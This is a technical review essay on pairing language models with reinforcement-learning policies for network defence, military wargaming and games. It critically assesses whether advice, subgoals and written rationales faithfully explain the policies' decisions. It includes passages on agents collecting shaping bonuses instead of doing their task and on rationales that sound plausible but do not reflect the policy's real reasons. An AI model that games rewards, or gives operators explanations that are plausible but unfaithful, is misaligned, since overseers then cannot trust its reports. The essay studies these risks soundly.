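The team built the system for cases in which the detector is wrong, but in those cases plain PPO did better than every version that used the language model. Towhid and colleagues attribute this to plain PPO's tendency to filter traffic. Filtering is the top-ranked response to four of the seven attack types, so an agent that filters almost everything will often be right by accident. This explanation seems plausible, but the experiment still found no benefit from the advice under the uncertainty it was meant to handle.

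The advised system also takes 0.88 seconds per decision, compared with 1.7 milliseconds for plain PPO. It is about 500 times slower because the policy still needs the language model's suggestion as an input after training, whereas the KL penalty is used only during training.

The evaluation is also partly circular. OpenAI's o1, GPT-4o and o3-mini ranked the actions for the reward. The top-ranked action for an attack earns 5 points, the next 4, and so on down to 1, while any action off the list loses 5. The agent tries actions, the graph stores their scores, and Phi-3.5 recommends the action that scored 5. The penalty then pushes the agent towards that action. On attack traffic, a high test reward therefore means that the agent agrees with the OpenAI models' first choices, including any mistakes they share. It does not show that those choices stop attacks, because the attacks were recorded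 in advance and no countermeasure could change them.

### Ask the Expert

Martinez and colleagues avoid the delay by using the language model only during training. Their software stores up to 200 *hard states*, moments when the attacker has just taken another machine. It first calls the language model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, after 20 rounds of play, and then every ten rounds. Each prompt contains up to 20 recent hard states, chosen for the sharpest falls in reward, with at most three for any one machine. It also includes the agent's actions, whether the reward then rose or fell, and the results of earlier advice.

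The bonus for an advised action changes the reward at a hard state from r to

r′ = r + 0.01 × w

The recommended action has a weight w of 1. As fallbacks, Restore, Remove and Analyse have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.15. For example, if the language model recommends Remove for the operational server, Remove gets a bonus of 0.01 and Restore gets 0.005. Before the first call to the language model, the default bonuses are 0.001 for Restore and 0.0005 for Remove. If a reply leaves out a machine that the attacker has just taken over, Restore gets the full bonus of 0.01 on that machine.

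Reward shaping can fail if the agent learns to collect the bonuses instead of doing its task. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that *potential-based* shaping avoids this. The developer assigns each state a score Φ, and each step adds γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state) to the reward. When these terms are discounted and summed over an episode, the intermediate scores cancel and only the first and last remain, so the agent cannot gain by taking a detour to collect bonuses. The bonuses in Ask the Expert do not have this form, and Martinez and colleagues do not claim the guarantee but rely on the bonuses being small.

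The server example shows how small these bonuses are. With the first section's simplified numbers, Restore is the better choice when the chance of root access exceeds 1/12.87, or 7.77%. If the language model recommends Remove, the bonuses raise that threshold to 1.005/12.87, or 7.81%. Bonuses this small can barely change which policy is best, so if the advice helps, it must do so by influencing early learning. The bonuses could have a larger effect if training rescales the rewards. Martinez and colleagues mention normalisation but do not say whether it applies to rewards.

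They tested the method on CAGE Challenges 1 and 2, against the direct attacker and one that sweeps the network section by section. Scores closer to zero are better. The early scores are from 50,000 steps in the first row and 100,000 in the others, and the final scores are from 300,000 steps.

| Challenge and attacker | Early, with advice | Early, plain PPO | Final, with advice | Final, plain PPO | Final, best potential-based |
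|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAGE 1, direct | −86.7 | −122.9 | −22.3 | −25.9 | −34.4 |
| CAGE 1, sweeping | −27.9 | −36.8 | −9.7 | −27.7 | −18.0 |
| CAGE 2, direct | −61.3 | −89.7 | −17.9 | −21.5 | −24.7 |
| CAGE 2, sweeping | −98.8 | −139.9 | −28.6 | −30.4 | −34.2 |

The early leads are large, but the final ones are mostly small, except against the sweeping attacker in CAGE 1. The final score of −17.9 against the direct attacker in CAGE 2 is also close to that of an ordinary PPO entry in the original competition, which lost between 16.55 and 17.84 points according to Kiely and colleagues. The training budgets and test procedures differed, but the advice seems to speed up training without making the final defender much better.

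It is unclear how much of the gain comes from the language model. Martinez and colleagues compare their method with plain PPO and with potential-based shaping, but they include no ablation, a test that removes one component to measure its effect. The obvious ablation would keep the bonuses and apply the Restore default to every machine without calling the language model. Without this test, readers cannot tell whether the gain comes from the model's advice or from a hand-set preference for Restore.

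The timing is another reason to doubt that the advice caused the early lead. Each round of play lasts 2,048 steps, so with the published settings the first call to the language model comes after about 41,000 steps. Only four training updates could have used the advice before step 50,000, when the advised agent was already 36 points ahead. Four updates with tiny bonuses may have been enough, but the lead could also have come from the weak defaults or from differences between training runs. Martinez and colleagues do not state how many runs they averaged.

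The earlier comparison by Tholl and colleagues found no noticeable gain from reward shaping, even with bonuses of up to 2.5 points. It used a different simulator and teacher, so the two results do not directly contradict each other, but it is odd that a bonus 250 times smaller worked so much better.

### A cybersecurity model as the teacher

In their main 2025 experiment, Tholl and colleagues used a more forceful method. The advice came from Cyber-Risk-Llama-8B, which scored highest among the four open models on their 100 questions. It scored 45.5 out of 100 when the network's condition came as structured data, but only 18 when the same information came as sentences.

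The team then had to work around two biases in the model's advice. The model favoured machines with "enterprise" in their names over the operational server, despite explicit instructions, so the team replaced the names with numbered labels. It then favoured whichever machines came first in the prompt, so the team sorted them by importance and added each machine's distance from the server. Some of the model's apparent ability to prioritise machines may therefore have come from the order of the list. The team also added definitions of the actions to the prompt.

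The agent trained in a modified CAGE Challenge 2, with 13 machines and additional actions such as Patch and Isolate. Scores in this version are positive, so they cannot be compared with those of Ask the Expert. Training combined a mask with an auxiliary loss.

The mask multiplies the probability of every action except the recommended one by a factor c, then rescales the probabilities so that they sum to 1. At first c is 0, which forces the agent to follow the advice. After episode 32, c rises by 0.25 every eight episodes, and from episode 64 the agent acts without the advice. If the adviser recommends Remove for the operational server, the running example changes as follows.

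| c | Probability of Restore | Probability of Remove | Probability of Analyse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.63 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.08 |
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The mask changes only which actions the agent tries, so training also adds the loss −ln π(recommended action) to change the policy itself. If the recommended action is Remove and the policy gives it a probability of 0.3, this loss is about 1.20, and it falls towards zero as the probability approaches 1. The weight of this loss declines on the same schedule as the mask, while the weight of the PPO loss rises.

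This first version made the agent far too confident. After 80 episodes of learning from the teacher alone, the agent gave one action a probability of 99.96%, whereas an agent that had trained by itself for 10,000 episodes gave its most probable action 54.86%. An operator who saw "Restore (0.9996)" might think the agent was nearly certain about the intrusion, although the high probability came mostly from the loss function.

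The team got better results by using the language model's probabilities for all the actions and machines instead of its single answer. With this change, the agent averaged about 55 points at the start of training, against about 25 for plain PPO. It also reached a good policy about 4,500 episodes sooner, though the final policies performed about equally well. This is decent evidence that a language model can speed up training and spare the agent many bad early decisions.

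Tholl, Rivest and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Knowledge from Large Language Models into Lightweight Reinforcement Learning Agents*, then studied what happens when the advice stops. A better prompt raised the language model's average score to about 70, above plain PPO's score. An agent that learned from this teacher started well but got worse as training shifted from the advice to the reward, and by roughly episode 2,000 it had fallen to the level of plain PPO. The team tried seven remedies, including withdrawing the advice more slowly and giving the network that estimates future reward a head start, but none produced an agent that consistently beat the teacher.

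They call this policy misalignment: the teacher and the reward favour different policies. Their alternative is *distillation*, in which the agent learns only from the teacher for 240 episodes and then stops learning. The distilled agent performs about as well as the teacher, with 64,910 parameters (adjustable weights) compared with the teacher's 8 billion. Plain PPO's average never stayed above the distilled agent's in 50,000 episodes, although plain PPO overtook the distilled agent on a separate seven-machine network.

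### Whether the advice explains the finished policy

If the policy restores the operational server and the training log contains a recommendation to restore that machine, the advice explains the decision only if it changed what the policy does in this situation and the change survived the rest of training. For the adviser's reasons to explain the decision too, the policy must also respond to the same evidence as the adviser did.

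An annealed penalty can undo the change. For a one-step decision, and taking L_RL as the negative of the expected return, the loss has a known best solution in which each action's probability is proportional to

π_LM(a) × exp(return(a) / λ)

The advice in the worked example favours Remove over Restore by 0.7 to 0.2, but at a 10% chance of root access, Restore is better by about 0.29 points. With λ = 1, the best policy still favours Remove, by about 2.6 to 1. Below λ ≈ 0.23 it favours Restore, by about 5 to 1 at λ = 0.1. The log would contain the same advice throughout, even after the policy had come to favour Restore.

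Something similar seems to have happened to the guided agent that fell back to plain PPO's level in the 2026 experiments. Equal scores do not prove that the advice had no lasting effect, since different strategies can score the same and early advice affects which situations an agent learns from. Even then, the log would cover only the policy's history.

The reward can also explain why a choice matches the advice. In Ask the Expert, the reward deducts 1 point for a Restore, while the largest bonus is 0.01 points. A policy that restores the server as advised may have learned to do so entirely from the penalties for losing it. In Towhid and colleagues' results, the advised agent and plain PPO, which had no adviser, both scored 5.0 on port scans. Both always chose to filter the traffic, so the advice was not needed to produce that choice.

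In their comparison of teaching methods, Tholl and colleagues used LIME, which varies the inputs around one observation to estimate how much each input contributes to a decision. After 500 episodes, one agent preferred the action its teacher recommended, but the recommendation ranked only 20th among the agent's inputs and appeared to push the agent away from that action. LIME gives rough estimates and this was a single test state, so the result is little evidence of how often agents ignore advice. It is still a good reason not to assume that advice influenced an agent just because the agent's action matches it. Towhid and colleagues append advice to the observation in much the same way, and they did not check whether their agent uses it.

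After the adviser is removed, as in Ask the Expert and the 2025 Canadian agent, there may be no advice about the current situation. A developer could show the original adviser today's alert and ask what it would do, but the adviser would write a new answer after the policy had chosen, without access to the policy's calculation.

The developer's conclusion is most plausible for distillation, because the agent learned only from the language model's choices. But Tholl and colleagues point out that they transfer the choice of action and leave the transfer of reasoning to future work. The language model may recommend Restore because of a suspicious file on the server, while the agent may have learned to restore the server on a schedule, as in the first section's example.

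Often the log contains no reasoning to transfer. Towhid and colleagues prompt the language model for only the name of an action, and Ask the Expert accepts only a fixed list of actions for each machine. To write a rationale from these logs, a person or another model would have to guess why the adviser chose each action.

The logs are still worth keeping because they can record which model gave the advice, what information it had and which actions earned a bonus. If a defender restores machines too readily, a developer can check how often the Restore default applied. If the defender neglects the operational server, the developer could check the order of machines in the prompt. Tholl and colleagues warn that a teacher's hallucinations may pass into the distilled agent, and a log would help to trace them. To find out whether the advice caused a habit, the developer could train a second policy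 without the advice, under otherwise identical conditions, and compare the two over several runs.

Towhid and colleagues' system allows a more direct check, because the language model's suggestion is still an input when the policy acts. A reviewer can change only the suggestion and run the policy again. If the policy makes the same choice whatever the suggestion, the suggestion did not determine that choice.

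## Language that comes before the action: goals, orders and reasoning

A goal, an order or a paragraph of reasoning that comes before an action can help to cause it, as an adviser's suggestion can. Researchers have built policies that write their orders in words, language models that set goals for a policy, and language models that learn from the results of simulated battles.

### A policy that writes orders

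ReLeGSim is a battalion-level wargame that Airbus Defence and Space and the German armed forces use to study AI for military planning. One side tries to take an area and the other has to hold it. Each side commands several companies and can request support such as artillery. Neither side sees the whole situation, so both have to scout. The simulator runs more than 600 times faster than real time, so a policy can train on a very large number of randomly generated battles.

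Möbius, Kallfass and colleagues (2022), in *AI-Based Military Decision Support Using Natural Language*, describe a policy that commands one side in short sentences. Its inputs are a map and a list of troops and ammunition with partial information about the enemy, which imitate what a staff would have. At each time step the policy writes one order of up to eight words from a vocabulary of 125. An order might send a company to observe an area or hide in a forest, and hand-written programs then carry it out. The orders are written by a small network with about 340,000 parameters, rather than a large language model, and it was trained on no text from outside this task.

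The team had started with a conventional list of 58,000 possible actions per step. When the policy writes an eight-word sentence instead, it only has to choose among 125 words eight times, and a mask blocks words that make no sense at that moment, such as the name of a destroyed company. This allows far more possible outputs, 125⁸ (about 6 × 10¹⁶), but nearly all of them are meaningless.

The team tried to teach the network grammar before tactics. It received a reward of 1 − (mistakes / 10) for each practice sentence, and after two hours of training it almost always wrote valid ones. In the simulator, however, it could not adapt its sentences to the battle, so writing a well-formed order was evidently a separate skill from choosing a sensible one. A network with lighter preparation did learn, but hardly better than one that started from random weights.

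The version with sentences needed only about 38% as many samples as the older version to reach a similar result. The older policy had to steer each company's movements, while the new one left the details to the hand-written programs, so the gain may have come from those programs and not from the sentences. Möbius and colleagues accept that this difference prevents a full comparison.

They also suggest that orders in natural language let an operator evaluate "the reasoning of AI". An operator can read an order, judge it against the map and overwrite it, which would be hard to do with a number between 1 and 58,000. But an order to observe an area, like "Restore the operational server" in the running example, states only the action, not the reason for it. One policy might give the order because the list of known enemy units is nearly empty, and another might give the same order because it always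 sends a company there early in a battle.

### Objectives and doctrine

An objective is closer to a reason, because the operator can change it and see what happens. Möbius, Kallfass and colleagues (2023), in *Incorporation of Military Doctrines and Objectives into an AI Agent*, gave the policy an objective in words as an extra input. Each objective has its own reward during training, and when several apply at once, the total is a weighted sum:

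R = w₁R₁ + w₂R₂ + …

The text and the reward have to change together, or the policy would learn to ignore the text. The text has no meaning for the policy beyond this pairing, so a numbered button with the same reward could replace "as few own losses as possible". An operator would have little reason to expect the policy to follow a sensible objective that had never appeared in training.

In the published example, the same trained policy moved its companies differently when the objective was to attack quickly than when it was to limit losses. Training took a week, or a billion simulated steps, on one server. A policy with three possible objectives learned more slowly at first than a policy with one, but eventually did better. These results are encouraging, but the evidence is a pair of maps and a learning curve, so it is hard to tell how reliably the policy follows its objective. An objective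 for the whole battle also explains little about any single order, since many different orders could keep losses low.

Doctrine enters the system mainly through hand-written programs, into which experts have to build their military knowledge. A parser turns the policy's text into commands for these programs. *Curriculum Interleaved Online Behavior Cloning for Complex Reinforcement Learning Applications* (Möbius, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) added another way to bring in doctrine. In the three easiest of 12 levels, a rule-based agent that follows military tactics also picks an action at each step, and a term in the training objective favours the same choice. The weight of this term falls to zero during training, much like that of the teacher's loss in the Canadian experiments. Reducing the weight too slowly could make the final policy worse.

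The policy's vocabulary is modelled on Battle Management Language, a formal language for military orders, but the policy never uses a doctrinal manual, so quoting one would not explain its orders.

By 2025 the team had stopped expressing orders in words. *Advancing Military Decision Support* (Möbius, Kallfass and colleagues, 2025) reports that the huge number of possible sentences hindered learning, too many orders were invalid, and the masks were difficult to build. The policy now picks a unit, then a type of action, then details such as a location.

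Their attempts to use rewards to make the policy follow an operational plan also failed. The reward function grew to over 200 lines of code with conflicting criteria. They replaced most of it with a hard mask that removes every action outside the plan. The mask gives a reliable but partial explanation. If it leaves a company three possible moves, the plan fully explains why the company did not go anywhere else, but not why it chose one of the three. The team is now exploring how to connect a large language model to a military simulation in KITCH, a study with the German armed forces.

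### Subgoals for a lower-level policy

In a hierarchical design, a language model chooses what to pursue and a policy works out how. *Subgoals* connect the two. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Stable Temporal Abstraction for Language Model Agents* (2026) defines a subgoal as a textual intermediate objective that normally takes several basic actions to complete. It splits each step into three decisions, which one can write as

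P(q, z, a) = π_b(q | s, z_old) × π_z(z | s, z_old, q) × π_a(a | s, z)

Here s is the current observation and history, z_old is the previous subgoal, q is the decision to keep or switch it, z is the resulting subgoal, and a is the action. For the operational server, the stated subgoal explains some of these decisions much better than others.

| Decision | Example | What the subgoal explains |
|---|---|---|
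| Keep or switch | Stop "find the intruder" and start "make the server safe" | Nothing about what prompted the switch |
| Choose a subgoal | "Make the server safe" instead of "keep production running" | Nothing, unless the language model also gives a faithful reason |
| Choose an action | Restore instead of Remove | Only as much as the action depends on the subgoal |

Suppose the policy gives Restore a probability of 0.6 under the subgoal "make the server safe" but only 0.2 under "keep production running". The subgoal then explains much of the preference for Restore, whereas it would explain none if the probability were 0.6 under both. Even in the first case, the subgoal doesn't fully explain why the policy prefers Restore to Remove, because Remove would also make the server safe if the intruder lacked root access. That choice depends on how the policy responds to the alert, which the subgoal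 doesn't describe.

Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba (2026) set out the basic loop in *Hybrid LLM-Augmented RL Agents for Complex Sequential Decision Tasks*. The language model reads the state and writes a subgoal, a plan and an explanation of the plan. The policy then picks an action from the state and the subgoal, a = π(s, g), and the language model revises the plan if necessary. They argue that the language gives transparent insight into the agent's decisions. In their formula, however, only the subgoal reaches the policy, so the explanation can affect an action only by affecting the subgoal. The paper is a useful description of the design but not evidence that it works, because the main results table contains what they call "realistic values inspired by benchmarks".

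*Hierarchical Control in Multi-Agent Games* (Hösch, Sestini and colleagues, 2026), a study from Electronic Arts and the KTH Royal Institute of Technology, provides better evidence from a video game. Two teams of two competed to hold a zone. About twice a second, the language model Gemma 3 27B assigned each player on its team one of four skills: Navigate, Combat, Secure or Retreat. A separate PPO policy for each skill controlled movement and firing 12.5 times a second.

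| Match (1,000 games each) | First team won | Second team won | Draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid against a single PPO policy | 67.0% | 19.2% | 13.8% |
| Hand-written rules against a single PPO policy | 72.2% | 16.8% | 11.0% |
| Hand-written rules against hybrid | 51.5% | 46.4% | 2.1% |

Hösch and colleagues call the hybrid and the hand-written rules statistically equivalent because the difference between them is not significant (p = 0.103). This is a bit generous, since the result from 1,000 games is compatible with the rules leading by up to about 11 percentage points. The hybrid's large win over the single PPO policy is also hard to attribute to the language model alone, because the language model received the state of the whole game, while the single policy received only information about each player's surroundings.

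Each assignment covers about six actions, so "Retreat" explains why a player left the zone but not the route it took. The assignment is relatively easy to check because the prompt describes the situation in coarse labels, such as HIGH, MEDIUM or LOW health. A developer could change the health label from LOW to HIGH and see whether the model still chose Retreat.

The players' reactions show the risk of reading reasons into behaviour. Nine of the 15 people who tried the game found the hybrid the most human-like opponent, and some felt that it had adapted to the way they played. But the prompt described only the current state of the game, with no record of their habits.

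A subgoal explains even less when several units share it. In *LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive NPC Behavior in Multi-Agent Combat Games* (2026), a language model switches a strategy label during a simulated squad battle, and all five computer-controlled characters receive the new label at once. One shared PPO policy then positions them. The label can explain why the squad became more aggressive, but not why one character went left and another right.

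Published military examples are fewer and less detailed. *Military reinforcement learning with large language model–based agents* (2025) uses weapon selection as its example. The Decoder's *Chinese researchers experiment with LLMs to control military drones* relays a South China Morning Post report on a project, then still in testing, by the Chengdu Aircraft Design Institute and Northwestern Polytechnical University. In that project the roles are nearly reversed. Reinforcement learning processes the sensor data, software converts the result into words, the language model makes the decision, and more software translates it into commands.

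The system reportedly made decisions up to ten times a second and outperformed both skilled human operators and pure reinforcement learning. The Decoder gives no scores or number of trials, so the claim is hard to assess. In this arrangement, a rationale from the language model could describe how the model used the information it received, but it could not reveal that the learned sensor processing had misread the data.

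All of these designs also rely on the lower level following the upper level's instructions. Möbius and colleagues report in the 2025 paper that when the ReLeGSim team tried a strict hierarchy of learning agents, the lower-level units struggled to balance obeying orders with responding to their own tactical situation. If a unit departs from its subgoal, displaying that subgoal would give the operator a clear but wrong explanation.

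### A language model trained in a combat simulator

A language model can also be the policy. In *Enhancing military decision-making through simulation-guided post-training of Large Language Models*, Becker and Rose (2026) of the University of the Bundeswehr Munich trained one to write courses of action. They used simulated outcomes to change the model's weights, whereas Goecks and Waytowich used a simulator only to score the plans that COA-GPT wrote.

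Their training algorithm is *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), a variant of PPO for language models. As *Toward Scientific Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) explains, GRPO does without PPO's second network, the one that estimates future reward. Instead, the model writes several answers to the same prompt, and training compares each answer's reward with the group's average:

advantage of answer i = rᵢ − (r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ) / n

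Training makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. A penalty based on KL divergence, the measure of difference that Towhid and colleagues used, keeps the model close to an earlier version of itself. In Becker and Rose's system, the reward depends on how the plan turns out in a combat simulator, so nobody has to label good and bad plans by hand.

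They report that the method significantly improved both the feasibility and the tactical quality of the plans, even with limited training. They present this as a proof of concept, and it is promising because a language model with no practice in the simulator has only its general knowledge to use. But like any policy trained in a simulator, the model may have adapted to the simulator's faults, and a test in the same simulator would not reveal this.

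The training method does little to make the written reasons faithful. In an invented example, the attacker has root access on the operational server, and the model writes four answers. The returns come from the simplified example in the first section.

| Action | Reason in the answer | Return | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restore | The alert suggests root access | −1 | +5.94 |
| Restore | This server is due for a restore | −1 | +5.94 |
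| Remove | The intruder lacks root access | −12.87 | −5.94 |
| Remove | A restore would stop production | −12.87 | −5.94 |

The simulator runs only the action, so both answers that recommend Restore get the same advantage, whatever their reasons. In the basic version of GRPO, that advantage applies to every token of the answer, including those that give the reason. Training therefore reinforces the irrelevant reason about the schedule as strongly as the good one. It also lowers the probability of a true statement, that a restore would stop production, because the action that came with it failed. The KL penalty helps keep the prose fluent.

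Reasoning written before the plan can still affect it under this kind of training, because that reasoning is part of the model's input when it writes the plan. If working through the terrain or the enemy's options leads to better plans, training will favour doing so. But the mission data are also in the prompt, and the model could reach the same plan from those data with different reasoning or none, which would make the reasoning a by-product. Reasons written after the plan cannot have caused it. Only an experiment that changes the earlier reasoning and observes the plan can show whether that reasoning affected it.

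### Whether a separate policy is still necessary

A separate policy may seem unnecessary if a language model can plan well. The language model can take on a new mission from a prompt, whereas Möbius and colleagues reported in 2024 that training a policy in ReLeGSim took up to three weeks. According to *A Hierarchical Hybrid AI Approach* (2025), reinforcement learning in combat simulations for wargaming had yet to surpass humans or hand-coded agents. A system can also use subgoals without having two models. In *HiPER* (2026), a single language model sets the subgoal, decides when to change it and takes the actions.

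The idea goes back at least to *Self Generated Wargame AI* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2023), in which GPT-4 assigned tasks to units in a computer wargame. GPT-3.5 controlled the individual units and could object to a task, giving reasons, and GPT-4 then planned again. Sun and colleagues concluded that language models were significantly better at making decisions than reinforcement learning.

The reported scores support this claim less clearly than the paper suggests. For reaching the objective, the language models scored 9,106 and the best reinforcement-learning agent scored 9,102. The language models scored clearly higher, at 10,504, only when given a document of expert advice, and they then had the lowest survival score of all six methods. All of these models are now several generations old, so the comparison is mostly of historical interest.

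The published orders are still instructive because each comes with a reason. In one set of ten, nearly every reason is some version of approaching the objective while avoiding the same two enemy units, so the reasons cannot explain why the ten units moved to ten different places.

The better arguments for a separate policy concern speed, cost and testing, and they would hold even if the language model chose equally well. A weaker argument is that language models are not yet good enough at strategy. *WGSR-Bench* (2025), a wargame benchmark, tested an example model from the Chinese company Zhipu and concluded that strategic reasoning was still at an early stage, but this is weak evidence about the far more capable models of late 2026.

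Hösch and colleagues consider language models too slow for low-level reactive control, which they leave to skill policies that act every 80 milliseconds. The Chinese report of ten decisions a second, if accurate, suggests that specialised systems can narrow this gap in speed. A drone or an automated network defence may need the faster policy. A planning aid probably does not, because a delay of several seconds hardly matters to staff drafting a course of action.

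Dilkes, Yazdanpanah and Stein (2025) note in *Reinforced Language Models for Sequential Decision Making* that reliance on large, expensive models often limits the use of language models as decision-making agents. They train smaller language models, using a version of GRPO for tasks with many steps, rather than add a separate policy. A conventional policy can be smaller still; the distilled Canadian network defender, for example, has fewer than 65,000 parameters. But training in a simulator is also expensive, so a separate policy makes economic sense mainly when a unit will face similar decisions many times, while the language model is likely to be cheaper for a one-off operation.

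Testing is the strongest argument, in part because it bears directly on explanations. *AGAMOTTO* (2026) reports that real-time or near-real-time simulation of tactical outcomes is feasible, and the ReLeGSim team runs thousands of simulated battles to find where a plan is weak. Suppose a test consists of 1,000 battles with 100 decisions each. At the speeds Towhid and colleagues measured, plain PPO would make those 100,000 decisions in under three minutes, while the system that consults a language model for each one would need about 24 hours. More hardware would shorten both times. A language model that writes one plan per battle would need only 1,000 calls, so the advantage is largest for systems that decide step by step.

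The same speed lets a reviewer investigating a decision rerun the policy on thousands of altered alerts, which would take much longer with a language model. Without the separate policy, the model that writes the reasons also makes the choice, but those reasons could still be false.

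## Explanations written after the policy has chosen

A *post-hoc explanation* is a rationale written after a trained policy has chosen an action. Usually, software gathers evidence about the choice, and a separate language model turns that evidence into prose. The text cannot influence the action, so its value as an explanation depends heavily on the evidence in the model's prompt.

| Evidence | Example for the operational server |
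|---|---|
| States and actions | Earlier alerts, and what the policy did after each one |
| Decision path | The yes-or-no tests by which a simple imitation of the policy arrives at Restore |
| Feature attributions | A score for how much each part of the observation contributed to Restore |
| Value estimates | The expected losses after Restore and after Remove |
| Simulated alternatives | A simulator run in which the defender tries Remove instead |

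### Templates and early user studies

Researchers generated explanations of this kind before large language models were available. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Milani, Topin and colleagues, 2022) describes two early approaches. Template systems, such as Hayes and Shah's 2017 system for robots, insert facts into fixed sentences, so their explanations are clear but rigid. Other systems learned to write freely from actions paired with explanations that people supplied. Milani and colleagues caution that the results may be plausible but invalid, in which case any trust they create is unfounded.

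Wu, Yan and colleagues (2022), in *Decisions that Explain Themselves*, interviewed ten practitioners who used explanation tools. One had tried a decision tree that imitated a game-playing policy. The tree could explain only obvious behaviour, in sentences such as "Unit A attacks because it sees Unit B", and it gave plainly wrong explanations when the units did something sophisticated.

LangXRL removes an object and its action from what the agent observes and checks whether the decision changes. It collects these effects in a graph and translates the graph into text. Seven developers and seven end users tried it. The developers found 20.9% more abnormal behaviours and limitations with LangXRL than with a baseline tool. When people worked with an agent, LangXRL improved results by 25.1% in a driving task and 16.9% in StarCraft II. Fourteen people is a very small sample, but the study measured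 what people could do with the explanations, not only whether they liked them.

### States and actions alone

The simplest evidence for an explanation is a record of what the agent observed and did. *Mental Modeling of Reinforcement Learning Agents by Language Models* (2024) examined whether a language model can work out an agent's behaviour from such a record. According to *Evaluating the effectiveness of LLMs for explainable deep reinforcement learning* (Belouadah, Ruiz-Rodríguez and colleagues, 2025), the models struggled to reconstruct the agent's intentions or policy without extra training or built-in assumptions.

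Explaining a policy from its log is difficult partly because several policies can fit the same log. If the log contains five alerts on the operational server, each followed by a restore, the policy could be responding to signs of root access or following a schedule. A language model trained on security manuals will probably give the first explanation.

Yang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Translate Policy to Language*, try to overcome this with training. Their explainer, a version of Llama with 8 billion parameters, reads the preceding states, actions and rewards, while the software hides the action it has to explain. This prevents the explainer from simply restating the decision. A second language model then reads the context and the explanation and estimates how likely each action is. The explainer earns a reward for each sentence that makes the hidden action more probable:

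reward for sentence i = P(true action after i sentences) − P(true action after i − 1 sentences)

For example, if "The alert suggests root access" raises the reader's probability of Restore from 0.4 to 0.7, the sentence gets a reward of 0.3. But "This server is due for a restore" could raise that probability just as much, so the reward gives the explainer little incentive to find the policy's actual reason.

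The readers in training are three small language models that stand in for people, and their judgments are noisy. Yang and colleagues therefore train a further network, called a rectified flow, to recover the human judgments underneath. They prove a bound on its error under the assumption that the noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σᵣ. With |A| possible actions, the raw feedback differs from human judgments by √|A| × σᵣ, whereas the error of the flow is at most

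ε + L × √|A| × |σ − σᵣ|

Here ε is the error in fitting the feedback, L is a constant close to 1 in many networks, and σ is the developers' guess at the noise, which they set to 1. If ε is negligible and L is 1, the bound is better than the raw feedback only when the real noise is above 0.5. The proof also concerns how people would judge an explanation, so it guarantees nothing about the policy's reasons.

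In battles from StarCraft II, GPT-4o inferred the hidden action from 76.4% of the explanations, compared with 64.0% when the explainer learned from the raw feedback and 58.2% when it learned only by copying example explanations. Removing direct statements of the action lowered the best result only slightly, to 74.3%. These are solid gains, but the example explanations came from OpenAI's o1-mini, which had seen the context and the correct action but not the policy. The explainer therefore began by copying the kind of rationales that Milani and colleagues warn about.

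The human results are less relevant here because the explanations concerned mathematics problems, not the actions of a reinforcement-learning policy. Forty-five people each read three explanations and identified the right answer 89.2% of the time, compared with 63.5% for the best alternative method.

### A decision tree that imitates the policy

Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, give the language model a readable stand-in for the policy. This *surrogate model* is a simple model that developers train to imitate the policy, in this case a decision tree, which reaches an action through a series of yes-or-no tests. The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) and the Army Research Laboratory funded part of the work. The method has three steps.

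1. *Imitation.* Software records the policy's actions in many states and trains the tree to choose the same ones. A tree that makes a small mistake can drift into unfamiliar states and make more mistakes there. To prevent this, an algorithm called DAgger lets the tree act, asks the policy what it would have done in the states the tree reached, adds those answers to the data and trains the tree again.
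2. *Extraction.* For the state in question, software follows the tree from its first test to the action at the end. The tests along the way are the *decision path*.
3. *Prompting.* Templates turn the path into short statements, such as "room (2, 2) contains rubble". The prompt also describes the environment, explains what the path means and includes three examples with explanations by a human expert. It warns that the agent may not always act optimally.

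In the first step, training looks for the tree π̂ with the smallest expected disagreement with the policy:

π̂ = arg min E[L(s, a, π)]

where π ranges over the permitted trees, a is the policy's action in state s, and L is a penalty for choosing differently.

Zhang and colleagues describe the method as needing only observed states and actions. It doesn't need the policy's weights, so it works for any kind of policy. But DAgger has to query the policy on new states, so an investigator who has only an old log could not run it.

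A tree can match most of a policy's choices and still get them wrong where mistakes do the most harm. VIPER, an earlier method in Milani and colleagues' survey, therefore trains the tree more often on critical states. It measures how critical a state is by the difference between the policy's expected return there and the return after the worst action. In the simplified server example, if Restore and Remove are the only actions, Restore returns −1 and Remove returns −12.87 with root access, a difference of 11.87. Without root access, Remove returns 0 and Restore returns −1, a difference of 1. VIPER would therefore give almost 12 times as much weight to the state with root access.

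### One move, two strategies

The main test of the decision-path method was a simulated search and rescue in a grid of 20 rooms. An engineer clears rubble and a medic rescues victims, some of whom are hidden under the rubble. Under the Search strategy, the team explores every room before it clears or rescues anything. Under Rescue, it clears rubble and rescues victims as soon as it finds them. Under Fixed, it ignores rubble and victims and follows a set pattern of movement.

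In one example, the engineer moves east from a room on the northern edge. The Search and Rescue strategies both produce this move, so an observer could not distinguish them by moves alone until the next one. But the decision path for Search consists largely of tests for whether rooms have been explored, while the path for Rescue tests for rubble. A reader who sees that the engineer's choice depended only on unexplored rooms can infer that the engineer is ignoring the rubble for now.

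Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-4 to explain such moves. They gave it either the decision path, a sample of the agent's past states and actions, or no information about the agent's behaviour beyond the current state and action. A human expert then checked whether each explanation identified the right strategy.

| Cases | With the path | With past states and actions | With neither |
|---|---|---|---|
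| Search, ambiguous move | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| Rescue, ambiguous move | 90% | 60% | 70% |
| Fixed | 80% | 5% | 0% |

GPT-4 tended to assume that a search-and-rescue team would rescue people as soon as possible. It therefore looked fairly competent when the team did so, but it was wrong every time the team was searching. Including the decision path corrected this assumption. This is good evidence that a language model may describe what a sensible agent would do rather than what the agent did, and that a decision path can prevent this error.

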